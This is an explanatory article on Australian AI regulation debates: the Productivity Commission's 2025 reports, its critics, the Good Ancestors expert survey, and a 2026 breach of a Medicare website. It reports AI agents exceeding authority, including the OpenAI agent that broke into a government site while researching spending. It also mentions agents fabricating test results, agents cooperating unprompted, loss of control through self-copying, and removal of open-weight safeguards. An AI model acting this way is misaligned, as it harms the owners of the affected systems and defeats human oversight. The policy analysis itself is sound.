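# AI safety advocates' criticism of the Australian Productivity Commission's 2025 interim report

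## What the Productivity Commission proposed, and who objected

The Productivity Commission is the Australian Government's independent advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy. It holds public inquiries and makes recommendations, which ministers need not follow. In August 2025 it advised the government to pause a plan for binding rules on high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) and to treat AI-specific laws as a last resort. AI safety advocates, meaning groups and researchers whose main concern is severe harm from the most capable AI systems, objected. They argued that existing Australian law does not cover the companies that build those systems or the most serious harms that could result from them. They wanted binding duties on developers, a national AI Safety Institute (a government body to study and test advanced AI), or both.

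The Productivity Commission released its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, for comment on 5 August 2025, ahead of a final report in December. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had requested it in December 2024 as one of five inquiries into raising productivity. Australia's productivity growth in the decade to 2020 was the slowest in 60 years, and Chalmers wanted reforms that governments could act on, with measurable benefits where possible. The terms of reference do not mention AI, but the Commission chose AI regulation as one of four topics, alongside data access, privacy law and digital financial reporting. It therefore wrote the AI chapter as part of an inquiry into growth, and nobody had asked it to assess catastrophic risk.

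### The guardrails

The Commission wanted to pause a plan that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) had released for consultation in September 2024, in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The paper proposed ten duties, called "mandatory guardrails", for developers (those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models) and deployers (those who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service). Both would have had to publish an accountability process, manage risks, control the quality and origin of their data, test their systems and monitor them after release, and keep a human able to intervene. They would also have had to tell people when AI was involved, give those affected a way to challenge the outcome, share information along the supply chain, and keep records. High-risk systems would have had to be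 assessed and certified as compliant before going on the market.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, including some their developers did not foresee, would have had to test them for dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government.

An AI system could count as high-risk because of its use. Organisations would judge this against principles covering harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to the wider economy and society. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would qualify, while software that pre-fills payroll information probably would not. General-purpose models have no single use to judge, so the department proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. It had not quite settled on this,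 because elsewhere in the paper it referred only to advanced, highly capable models, and it asked whether a threshold of computing power might identify them.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave two main reasons why existing law was inadequate. Many current laws apply to businesses that use AI but not to those that develop it, and they often act only after harm has occurred. The department offered three legal options: writing the guardrails into existing laws one sector at a time, passing framework legislation that other laws could refer to, or passing a stand-alone Australian AI Act with its own enforcement. Consultation closed in October 2024. Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025) noted in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, a commentary from the law firm Allens, that the government had still not indicated its direction when the interim report appeared.

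### The three draft recommendations

Draft recommendation 1.1 is to expand and finish the "gap analyses", reviews of whether existing law covers a harm that AI may cause and, if not, how to amend it. The Productivity Commission wanted the government to "continue, complete, publish and act on" the reviews under way as soon as possible, and to start any missing ones immediately. Each review should consider:

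- the uses of AI
- the additional risk of harm that AI poses in a specific use, compared with the status quo
- whether existing frameworks cover that risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement, and if not, how to modify them.

Any regulatory response must be "proportionate, risk-based, outcomes-based and technology-neutral where possible". A technology-neutral rule addresses a harm or an outcome, whatever technology causes it.

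Under draft recommendation 1.2, the government should consider AI-specific regulation only for uses of AI where "existing regulatory frameworks cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle the issue" and technology-neutral regulations "are not feasible".

Draft recommendation 1.3 applies the same criteria to the guardrails. Under it, the government should apply the guardrails only to circumstances that lead to harms existing frameworks cannot mitigate, and where new technology-neutral regulation is not possible. The government should also pause steps to make the guardrails mandatory until the reviews are complete.

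It is unclear how long that pause would last. The recommendation would end it once the reviews were complete, but in the body of the chapter the Commission also wanted the government to act on them first. It listed four public federal reviews, covering health care, medical devices, consumer law and copyright, two of which had reported. It asked for urgency but set no date.

### The Commission's case

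The Productivity Commission had already made this argument in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), its submission on the guardrails paper, where it objected to measuring AI against a world without risk. A self-driving car should be compared with a competent, licensed human driver, and a diagnostic tool with what doctors can do without it, which may be limited in parts of rural Australia. A regulator who compares AI with a risk-free world will sometimes block technology that would have made people safer.

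The Commission said governments should first ask whether existing rules deal with the risk, then whether clearer or amended rules and better-resourced regulators could, and write new rules only where the benefits exceed the costs. It therefore rejected a cross-economy AI Act, which it expected to overlap with other laws and to depend on how courts interpreted it. For general-purpose models, it advised the government to "wait and see how the technology develops" and address real risks as they emerged. It thought rules aimed at hypothetical harms would be either ineffective or too broad.

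In the interim report the Productivity Commission added an estimate of what Australia stood to gain. Published studies put AI's effect on multifactor productivity (output for a given quantity of labour and capital together) anywhere between 0.5% and 13% over a decade. The Commission began with the lowest of them, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied the share of economic activity that AI would affect, 4.6%, by the productivity gain there, 11.5%, to get 0.53%. It considered both inputs too low. Computing costs are falling and firms can buy ready-made tools, so it assumed that AI would pay for itself in 70% of the tasks exposed to it, where Acemoglu had assumed 23%. With a fifth of all tasks exposed, that raises the affected share to 14%. It also assumed that in half of cases AI would save capital as well as labour, which raises the gain to 16.4%. The calculation then runs:

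0.14 × 0.164 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%

Dividing by labour's 53% share of income gives labour productivity growth of about 4.3%, or roughly A$116 billion on a GDP of A$2.67 trillion.

The Commission called the result "back of the envelope", stressed the considerable uncertainty, and thought gains above 2.3% likely. Its release page said AI would add "more than $116 billion" over the next decade. The figure is how much higher a single year's output would be once the gains had arrived, though the wording could suggest a ten-year total. It is an estimate of what AI may be worth, and reading it as the cost of regulation would be a more serious mistake. The Commission acknowledged in an appendix that it had not been able to estimate the effects of AI reforms directly, so the guardrails might have cost a good part of that sum or hardly any of it.

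The chapter relies most on the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. AI lets people do antisocial things better, more cheaply and on a larger scale, but fraud, discrimination and faked images all existed before it, and the law already covers them to some extent. The Commission concludes that regulators should address the additional risk rather than start afresh. This argument is persuasive for the cases the Commission discussed at length, such as deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion, energy use and copyright. But its own list of possible harms, taken from the International AI Safety Report, also includes biological and chemical attacks and loss of control over AI systems, which the Commission discussed much less.

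The Productivity Commission found the government's existing voluntary guardrails reasonable and especially useful to small businesses. It objected to making them compulsory without first working out which risks needed rules specific to AI. It argued that existing law, perhaps with amendments, could control some high-risk uses, and that others needed new laws that define the harm without referring to the technology, such as Parliament's 2024 ban on sharing sexual images without consent, whether real or fake. Only the remaining uses would need AI-specific rules. Mandatory guardrails would have applied to all of these uses, and possibly to most commercial chatbots, so many firms would have had to follow two sets of rules to achieve the same outcome.

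The evidence that such rules deter investment is weaker. The Commission pointed to the European Union's privacy law, after which venture investment in EU technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States. For AI, it relied mainly on what businesses had told the inquiry, and several of them complained that they didn't know what the rules would be. The software company MYOB wanted clarity about timelines and legal responsibility. The health care company Montu feared overreach but added that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own". A firm decision to legislate might also have reduced some of that uncertainty. The Commission replied that new rules would need testing in court, and that stating a preference for existing law would reassure investors more.

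It also argued that Australia does best as a "regulation taker" that follows larger economies and adds little of its own, because it imports much of the AI it uses and its own producers mostly want to sell abroad. Events since 2024 had strengthened this argument. The department had drawn heavily on a Canadian bill, which stalled before Canada's 2025 election. Japan had passed a law without penalties, and the US federal government was removing barriers to AI, which left the EU's AI Act with few counterparts.

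### One use taken through the questions

The Commission's model for a gap analysis was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. A rural clinic, for example, might want to use AI software that helps a doctor diagnose patients.

The software has a specific use in a known setting, and a known person relies on its output. To find the additional risk, a reviewer compares the software with a doctor working without it. The software may catch illnesses the doctor would miss, but it may also fail in new ways. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited an AI-driven oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment.

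Existing law largely covers that risk, because medical devices must already meet safety requirements before sale, and the TGA's guidance is that developers of such software should show that their data suits Australian patients. According to the Productivity Commission, the TGA found its framework robust, recommended incremental changes such as updated definitions, and saw close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules. The software therefore fails the first criterion for AI-specific regulation, and applying the guardrails as well would make developers prove the same things twice.

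The department had anticipated this. Its outline of an AI Act allowed for excluding medical devices that the TGA already regulated, so the two bodies largely agree on this example. They differ over the default for AI that no such regulator covers. The method works smoothly here because there is a specific use to examine, a status quo to compare it with, and a regulator that can act before the product reaches anyone.

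### The critics

Business groups welcomed the interim report, and Chalmers told reporters that the government could "chart a middle course", according to Information Age. Unions, the Greens and digital rights groups objected, mostly on grounds other than AI safety, including jobs, copyright, privacy and consent. Accounting Times' *‘Tech bros get all the benefits’* (2025) covers the reactions of unions and the Greens, and Digital Rights Watch's *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) is an example of the digital rights groups' objections.

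The list of organisations somewhat overstates the number of independent critics concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Good Ancestors, a charity that develops and advocates policy, coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a campaign known for its open letters. The two are not independent, since Greg Sadler runs the charity and speaks for the campaign (Australians for AI Safety, 2024). Two weeks after the interim report, Good Ancestors also published the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of experts. Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety and ethics, replied separately with *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025).

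The academics work at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), the University of Queensland, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) and elsewhere. Some contributed to the earlier plan. Kimberlee Weatherall of ADM+S sat on the expert group that advised on the guardrails (ADM+S Centre, *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*, 2024). The department also cited a survey by the Queensland researchers Saeri, Noetel and Graham on what the public expects of government.

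Several of these critics accept a fair amount of the Commission's reasoning. Gradient Institute (2025) granted that its approach can work well for traditional technologies and for some forms of AI. In *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report*, Davis, Sacher and Santow of UTS wanted the costs of AI risks counted in the productivity projections. But Davis also co-wrote *AI productivity and regulatory certainty* with Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues, a joint paper with the e61 Institute, an economic research body. The paper favours a pragmatic approach that prefers technology-neutral rules.

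## The argument that advanced AI does not fit the Commission's method

Gradient Institute accepts the principles behind the draft recommendations but argues that they do not suit every kind of AI. Its submission of 15 September 2025 covers only "advanced AI", a term from the International AI Safety Report 2025, a review of the scientific evidence by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The term refers to today's most capable general-purpose systems and any more capable ones that follow, but not to older kinds of AI, such as the credit-scoring models that lenders have used for decades. The interim report did not make this distinction, so the Commission's advice applied to both.

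### Replacing "AI" with another technology

Gradient first imagines that the recommendations concerned some other new technology, such as a new form of transport, with fixed capabilities that scientists understood well and that people could control by controlling where they used it. Gradient argues that the guiding principles would read the same. It calls them a "standard regulatory playbook" and concludes that the Commission treated all AI as conventional enough for this approach.

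On its own, the exercise shows only that the principles are general, which the Commission would probably welcome, since it wanted rules that would outlast any one technology. A general method can still give different results for different technologies, because the reviewer assesses each one's uses and risks. Gradient defined the substitute technology as one with fixed capabilities that is scientifically understood and can be controlled through its use. Its objection therefore depends on whether advanced AI lacks these features and whether that should matter to a regulator.

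Transport also fits the Commission's argument poorly, because the Commission's final report named motor vehicles as a case where technology-neutral rules are not enough. A vehicle model must meet Australian Design Rules before anyone can import it. Those rules apply to the vehicle regardless of how its owner uses it, and several critics want a similar approach for AI models. However, engineers know how to test a car and do not yet have equally reliable tests for AI models.

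### Pace, use and understanding

Gradient Institute finds three assumptions in the recommendations and argues that each conflicts with a property of advanced AI. The first assumption is that AI will change slowly enough for gap analyses to keep up. In response, Gradient quotes the safety report's judgement that future advances could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Gradient is referring to how fast the technology itself becomes more capable, which is separate from how fast people adopt it. Its claim is only that this pace is unknown. Progress might turn out to be slow, in which case the Commission's timetable would have been fine.

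Gap analyses are slow. The Productivity Commission used the medicines regulator's review as a model, but many of that review's findings required further review and consultation, which the regulator planned to continue into 2026. The legislative part of the review covered only one Act. The Commission expected the full set of gap analyses to "encompass most areas of civil and criminal law" and wanted them done urgently, but it is hard to see how work that broad could be done quickly. New legislation can be just as slow. Canada's AI bill had been before parliament since June 2022 when it lapsed. Dropping the gap analyses in favour of an AI Act would not necessarily have given Australia rules any sooner.

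When it discusses AI's benefits, the Commission accepts that AI is unpredictable. The productivity estimates it collected differ by a factor of 26, and it calls new AI products "difficult to predict or anticipate". A footnote on AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein structures, quotes a Nobel laureate in chemistry who thought the program's results had "occurred decades before many people would have predicted". The chapter does not apply the same uncertainty to AI's harms, where it would be a reason to prepare for harms that have not happened yet.

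The second assumption is that governments can manage risk mainly one use at a time. Gradient Institute responds by citing the safety report's finding that the "breadth of use cases complicates safety assurance", because people use general-purpose systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated. It asks what happens to a use that appears after the gap analysis ends. The Commission partly answers this in its final report, where it describes gap analysis as something agencies should repeat and tells reviewers to consider uses that are likely in the near future.

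A more serious difficulty is who would do the reviews. The Commission assigns each gap analysis to the agency "with existing expertise in the use cases that are likely to lead to harm". This works for medical devices, but loss of control over an AI system, which is on the Commission's list of possible harms, is not a use of AI. In the chapter, the Commission does not identify which agency would examine it. Reviews that start from uses could therefore miss it even if they all finished on time. This seems to be Gradient's strongest point, because it would hold even if AI progressed slowly.

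The third assumption is that policymakers, regulators and courts can understand AI well enough to judge its risks. According to the safety report, even developers "understand little about how their models operate internally", and Gradient doubts that outsiders could do better. Regulators can sometimes judge risks without this kind of understanding. They approve some medicines without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show what they do. But trials are informative because the drug stays the same and doctors prescribe it for known conditions, whereas developers keep changing their models and users keep finding new uses for them. The lack of understanding therefore matters most in combination with the other two properties, and Gradient calls that combination exceptional.

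More recent evidence also supports this argument, although it comes from the same critic, Gradient Institute. Its later explainer described AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in training and testing at frontier laboratories. Each agent was meant to work alone, but they found one another and began cooperating without explicit instruction. A reviewer listing the uses of AI would have had little reason to include this behaviour.

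### Acting early without knowing much

If the worst harms could come suddenly and be irreversible, a regulator who waits for evidence may get it from a disaster. But this does not necessarily mean the government should have legislated at once, because rules written without that evidence are likely to be poorly targeted. If developers learned to get dangerous capabilities out of less computing, for example, the department's possible threshold of computing power would miss dangerous models while still catching many harmless ones. A certificate of compliance would also mean little if nobody could reliably assess the model it described.

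Gradient Institute concludes that the most urgent step is "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today" but to build the scientific capacity to make good rules, through a new national body. It calls the draft recommendations "fundamentally flawed" and potentially unsafe, but it objects to the reasoning behind the pause on guardrails rather than asking the government to go ahead with them. It argues that the Commission assumed, without showing, that gathering evidence step by step was safe or that the risks in the meantime were acceptable.

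That conclusion fits the premises better than a demand for immediate rules would. But a research body takes time to staff, and it would not make any model safer in the meantime. If progress were extremely rapid, the new capacity could arrive too late, just as the gap analyses could. Gradient also wants the government to have powers to intervene quickly where necessary, but does not specify the powers or what finding should trigger them.

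Some duties are less exposed to this problem because they mainly produce information. The guardrails paper included two such duties: testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and telling the government about large training runs. Neither requires the regulator to know in advance which harm will occur. Gradient does not consider these duties separately from broad regulation. Good Ancestors came closer in *Mandatory Guardrails*, its account of its response to the 2024 proposals. It supported meaningful obligations on developers of frontier systems but warned that a single set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would regulate too much, too little or both.

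### Critics who wanted the guardrails to continue

Other critics thought the government already knew enough to act. In the ADM+S response, *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, Sheard, Suzor and colleagues objected that the Commission had not properly engaged with regulatory gaps identified in earlier consultations. They also thought it had disregarded many recent findings by regulators, government departments and law reform bodies, and misdescribed developments overseas.

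Gradient thinks gap analysis may miss the most important gaps, whereas ADM+S thinks others had already found many of the gaps. If ADM+S is right, pausing until the reviews were complete would partly have meant waiting for information the government already had. The Commission could reasonably reply, however, that the work of deciding how to fill those gaps was still unfinished.

According to the Productivity Commission's final report, ADM+S also argued that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that applying any existing law to them is "extremely difficult", and that overarching AI legislation is needed to make the existing laws work. For example, someone who sues over harm from an AI system may be unable to show what went wrong or whose fault it was without records of how the developer built and tested it. On this view, the Commission was wrong to propose considering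 guardrails only after existing law had proved inadequate, because the lack of guardrails might be part of the reason it was inadequate.

Alex Antic of UNSW Canberra made a simpler case a week after the interim report, in *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (The Policymaker, 2025). He agreed that gap analyses were important but thought they "should inform and refine guardrails, not postpone them". He thought minor amendments could not adapt existing law to frontier models. Consumer law and medical device regulation do not account for deception or autonomous planning by AI systems, and cybersecurity law does not address the use of AI in bioengineering. He compared pausing the guardrails to the early treatment of social media, which governments regarded as harmless until it proved harmful.

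Antic's list could reasonably guide a gap analysis, but it does not replace one. He does not discuss particular provisions, and another law may contain a rule on bioengineering even if cybersecurity law does not. He also writes that Australians face risks "we do not yet understand and cannot yet control". That is a reason for urgency, but it also makes it harder to decide what the guardrails should contain, which is why Gradient put capacity first.

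In their *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025), Davis, Sacher and Santow of the University of Technology Sydney argued that searching the whole of Australian law for deficiencies was too big a task and unnecessary. They preferred a quick, high-level review of the areas where AI posed the greatest risk, alongside work on the guardrails. The guardrails would be framework legislation, a default set of definitions and rules from which other laws could depart. Like the Commission, they still favoured targeted, technology-neutral reform as the first choice. In *Submission—Productivity Commission’s Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025), the Australian Academy of Science also declined to support the pause.

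Good Ancestors answered the Productivity Commission's early questionnaire and then made a submission on the interim report. The Commission cited the questionnaire response for the concerns that AI could make harmful acts such as terrorist attacks easier to commit and that it might be developing faster than regulators could respond. It counted the submission among those that disagreed with delaying mandatory rules, many of which argued that the speed of development called for dedicated legislation.

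A year earlier, Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* had given Treasury a fuller explanation of why technology-neutral rules might not protect people in practice. Australian businesses that deploy AI often cannot understand or control the risks of a model that someone else built, so a rule that applies to them does little to make the model safer. The charity also advised policymakers to judge the law against the systems they should expect in the coming years. This would remove much of the disagreement between the Commission and its critics over timing, since a gap analysis of expected systems could be done before harm appears. The Commission's instruction to consider uses in the near future partly follows this approach.

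### The Commission's reply

The Commission submitted its final report on 10 December 2025, after the government, in its National AI Plan, had moved away from the guardrails. The Commission welcomed that decision and replied to some of its critics in a section of the AI chapter called "The PC's blueprint for AI regulation". It cited ADM+S, Davis and colleagues, Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia, a group concerned with catastrophic risk. Gradient's submission appears in the appendix that lists all 774 submissions, but the chapter does not cite it or consider whether advanced AI needs separate treatment. The chapter comes closest in a footnote on the Bletchley agreement, which Australia has signed and which treats frontier AI as a cross-border risk that requires safety testing.

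The Commission replied to those who feared delay that gap analyses are themselves a form of protection, because they help to ensure that existing law is properly applied. It still considered them a prerequisite for AI-specific rules. It rejected the proposal to do both in parallel because the guardrails, as proposed in 2024, would have been designed without the results. That objection is accurate for the 2024 version but weaker against the proposal by Davis and colleagues, who had suggested framework legislation partly so that other laws could depart from it where necessary. The Commission's only objection to that version was its general concern that any new overarching law creates uncertainty.

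In its final report, the Commission also objected that the guardrails regulate processes, such as testing and risk management, and "thus do not directly prevent harm". It prefers rules about outcomes, which is sensible for most harms because a penalty after one case deters the next. That preference is much less convincing for a harm so large that no later penalty could make up for it, because a government may then have little to regulate except the precautions. The Commission also did not suggest removing the similar process requirements in medical device law.

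The Commission conceded more on liability. Its final report acknowledges that AI may make it unclear whether the developer, deployer or user is responsible for a harm, and that a model's opacity may make causation harder to prove. The Commission accepted that guardrails "may be a solution for some" of these problems, but thought them too rigid as a general answer because they would be unnecessary in some high-risk uses and insufficient in others. It wanted gap analyses to establish which laws needed guardrails.

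The draft allowed AI-specific regulation only where technology-neutral rules were not feasible. Final recommendation 1.2 also allows it where such rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm", so a critic no longer has to show that a neutral rule is impossible, only that it would not work well enough. It still requires that existing frameworks cannot be adapted sufficiently. But the recommendation now names the EU AI Act and the guardrails as examples of regulation that should be a last resort, and the Commission has dropped its separate recommendation to pause the guardrails.

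The new wording is a little odd if read literally. It permits AI-specific regulation "only for use cases of AI" that meet the two criteria, and then applies this test to economy-wide laws, which do not concern any one use. Gradient's objection about general-purpose systems therefore still applies. A law on frontier models would have to meet the criteria through particular uses, but the reason for such a law is that nobody can list the models' uses in advance.

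The Commission's guidance on types of legal gap could still lead to such a law. If AI makes an existing crime much more likely, as it might with a biological attack, the Commission would first try better enforcement or heavier penalties, and consider technology-specific law if those failed. Heavier penalties are unlikely to deter someone already planning mass murder, and they do not affect the developer whose model helped. If AI creates a new harm, the Commission would first look for a technology-neutral rule. It is difficult to imagine a rule on loss of control over AI that would not in practice be a rule about AI. An agency that followed the guidance carefully might well recommend binding duties on frontier developers, if it were assigned the task.

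Such duties do not require an economy-wide act. The final report's new appendix on international AI regulation surveys the 38 OECD countries and finds that jurisdictions with broad AI laws produce about 35% of the group's GDP. It puts California in a separate category for narrow laws because of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Commission did not discuss whether a law of that kind would suit Australia.

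## Whether Australian law covers the risks: an expert survey and an actual breach

The Productivity Commission wanted existing law reviewed before any AI-specific rules were introduced. Good Ancestors tried to supply such a review for general-purpose AI with its Australian AI Legislation Stress Test. Ten months later, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, which gave both sides a real case to cite.

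### The Stress Test

Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The results also appear in Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on Australia's cyber security strategy. Neither document explains how the charity recruited the experts.

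The experts considered five threats:

- unreliable agent actions, where an AI agent tries to do what its user wants but does it badly, for example by inventing the results of a security test
- unauthorised agent actions, where an agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend or exceeds its authority
- open-weight misuse, where someone strips the safety features from a model whose parameters ("weights") the developer has published, and uses it to do harm
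- access to dangerous capabilities, where a model gives people specialised knowledge, such as how to make biological, chemical or cyber weapons
- loss of control, where an AI system escapes human control, perhaps by copying itself or repeatedly improving itself.

For each threat, Good Ancestors asked whether the Australian Government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. The method came from the United Kingdom's National Risk Assessment, according to *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), The Strategist's article on the results. Australia has no such assessment.

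Moderate harm begins at about 9 deaths or A$20 million in economic cost, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and severe harm at 201 deaths or A$2 billion. Catastrophic harm means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. In the table, "likely" means a chance of at least 55%, and "high impact" means significant harm or worse.

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or greater harm likely within five years | High impact if it occurs | Catastrophic if it occurs |
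|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 78% | 71% | 48% | not stated |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the top policy priority, although only a third of them thought harm from it was likely.

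### Likelihood and severity

The 54% for loss of control in the table is the share of experts who thought the harm would be catastrophic if it happened, not the share who expected a catastrophe. Only 18% thought that even moderate harm was likely. The Strategist puts the experts' estimate of the likelihood at 10–20%. Someone could consistently give loss of control a one-in-ten chance and also rate it catastrophic.

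Setting priorities depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Most of the experts thought unreliable agents were likely to cause harm, but just over half expected that harm to be moderate at worst. Even if that harm were certain and at the top of the moderate band, it would mean 40 deaths, whereas a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths. On these figures, the least likely of the five threats could deserve more attention than the most likely. The calculation is rough because it combines typical answers to separate questions, and the experts may have taken "potential" severity to mean either the usual outcome or a bad one.

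The press release leaves out a condition on the 42% figure for dangerous capabilities. It gives the figure as the share of experts who estimated that the threat would kill more than 1,000 Australians a year, or cost more than A$20 billion, unless the government regulated effectively. In the submission, that estimate applies only if the threat occurs.

The Strategist article is more careful about this, but it also claims that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. This compares the opinions of 64 people with a British government assessment. Pandemics have happened often enough for analysts to estimate their frequency, whereas the estimate for loss of control rests almost entirely on judgement.

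### How much weight the survey can bear

When Good Ancestors ran the survey, it already wanted an AI Safety Institute and binding duties on developers. It chose the threats and wrote the definitions, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The percentages describe the 64 respondents, not experts in general, and 54% of them is about 35 people.

Good Ancestors asked about government "measures", but the press release reported the answers as being about "current laws". A respondent could reasonably call the measures inadequate because regulators lack staff or technical knowledge, even if the law were sound. The Productivity Commission also wanted regulators to have more resources. The 93% figure for loss of control is therefore evidence of a lack of preparation, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the law.

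The percentages record the experts' overall judgement and do not point to particular provisions, so they are not a gap analysis in the Commission's sense either. They are still useful because they identify threats that a proper review should cover, including some that the Commission had not assigned to any agency.

A larger study partly supports the ranking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 international experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and placed dangerous capabilities among the five sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert spread probability across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This avoids much of the confusion between likelihood and severity. But these experts were not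 assessing Australian law, and the two studies are not fully independent, because Alexander Saeri of MIT FutureTech, which published the larger study, contributed to the Stress Test.

### Who can manage the risk

Greg Sadler, the survey's lead author, complained that no regulator was responsible for general-purpose AI models themselves. This legal argument underlies the survey but does not depend on its percentages. Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aviation. Australians for AI Safety also conceded that existing regulators could address some of the risks if the government resourced and coordinated them properly.

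Sadler argued that the law should place each risk on whoever can best manage it. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside someone else's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. Good Ancestors added that developers can use their terms of service to pass risks to deployers who have no practical way to manage them. It also told Treasury that many businesses feel pressure to adopt AI before they can assess it.

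This argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities, where there is often no Australian deployer but the developer can test the model and add safeguards before release. Good Ancestors said in its submission that no regulation required developers to assess models for dangerous information or stopped them from releasing models that posed these risks.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate because the developer loses control of them after release. Good Ancestors cited research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with about 95% once the researchers removed the safeguards. Any duty would have to apply before release. If the developer is overseas and anyone can download the weights, an Australian duty may achieve little by itself.

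The argument is much weaker for unreliable agents. Good Ancestors gave the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025. A business using such an agent cannot fix the model, but it can keep backups and limit what the agent can change. Ordinary duties on deployers to use agents carefully could prevent many failures of this kind.

### Crimes that nobody intended

Serious offences usually require both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Good Ancestors pointed out that an AI agent can separate the two. In its example, a user asks an agent to do market research, and the agent breaks into confidential databases. The user never asked for a break-in, the developer may not have wanted one, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it is not a person.

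The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore found a similar difficulty after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its paper *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies two federal Criminal Code offences that could apply if such a case had a link to Australia: unauthorised access to restricted data (section 478.1) and unauthorised modification of data (section 477.2). Prosecutors would have to prove, among other things, that a person intended the access or modification, which could be difficult if the model acted on its own. Much of the evidence might also be overseas.

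Criminal law often leaves accidents to the civil courts, where a claimant may only need to prove carelessness. But the ADM+S Centre observed that courts had decided almost no test cases on AI in negligence, consumer law or discrimination law. A victim might well have a claim, but no lawyer could be confident of the outcome.

Still, Parliament could close the criminal gap without an AI Act, for example by making it an offence to run software while recklessly ignoring the risk that it will break into other people's computers. The Commission prefers this sort of amendment, which would apply to both AI agents and older automated software.

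### The view that existing law is enough

Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, defended this approach in Dudley-Nicholson's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, an article from the week of the government's August 2025 economic roundtable. "If there's something an AI system shouldn't do, then no system should do it," he said. He expected AI-specific laws to enrich lawyers, who would argue their clients' products were not AI. He still thought the current law was incomplete. In his view, governments could strengthen the rules on privacy, copyright and access to data, and should legislate about the new things AI makes possible, as long as the rules applied to any system that did them.

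Damian Kassabgi, chief executive of the Tech Council, which represents technology companies, said that privacy intrusion, copyright breaches and defamation were already illegal. He said Australia needed an AI strategy and plan but not an AI act, and that it would be more productive to train regulators and departments in how current laws apply.

Kassabgi is right about his examples, but none of them is among the five threats in the Stress Test. Showing that the law already covers defamation does not help establish whether it covers loss of control, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

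Webb's principle is a better test because it applies to any harm. It works well for unauthorised agent actions, since nobody's software should break into a database. It is less useful for dangerous capabilities. A general ban on helping someone build a weapon could cover a person, a manual and a model, but it would probably apply to a developer only if they had known about the attack. It would not require developers to test models before release, which is the duty the critics most wanted.

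Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales objected mainly to the delay. He thought Australia should already have a plan after an expert group, a Senate inquiry and two public consultations. People in the industry had told him they were holding back investment because they did not know what would be legal. Walsh could accept either more vigorous use of existing laws or a separate act, as long as the government chose one.

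### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. This account comes from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the breach happened during training and evaluation.

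OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

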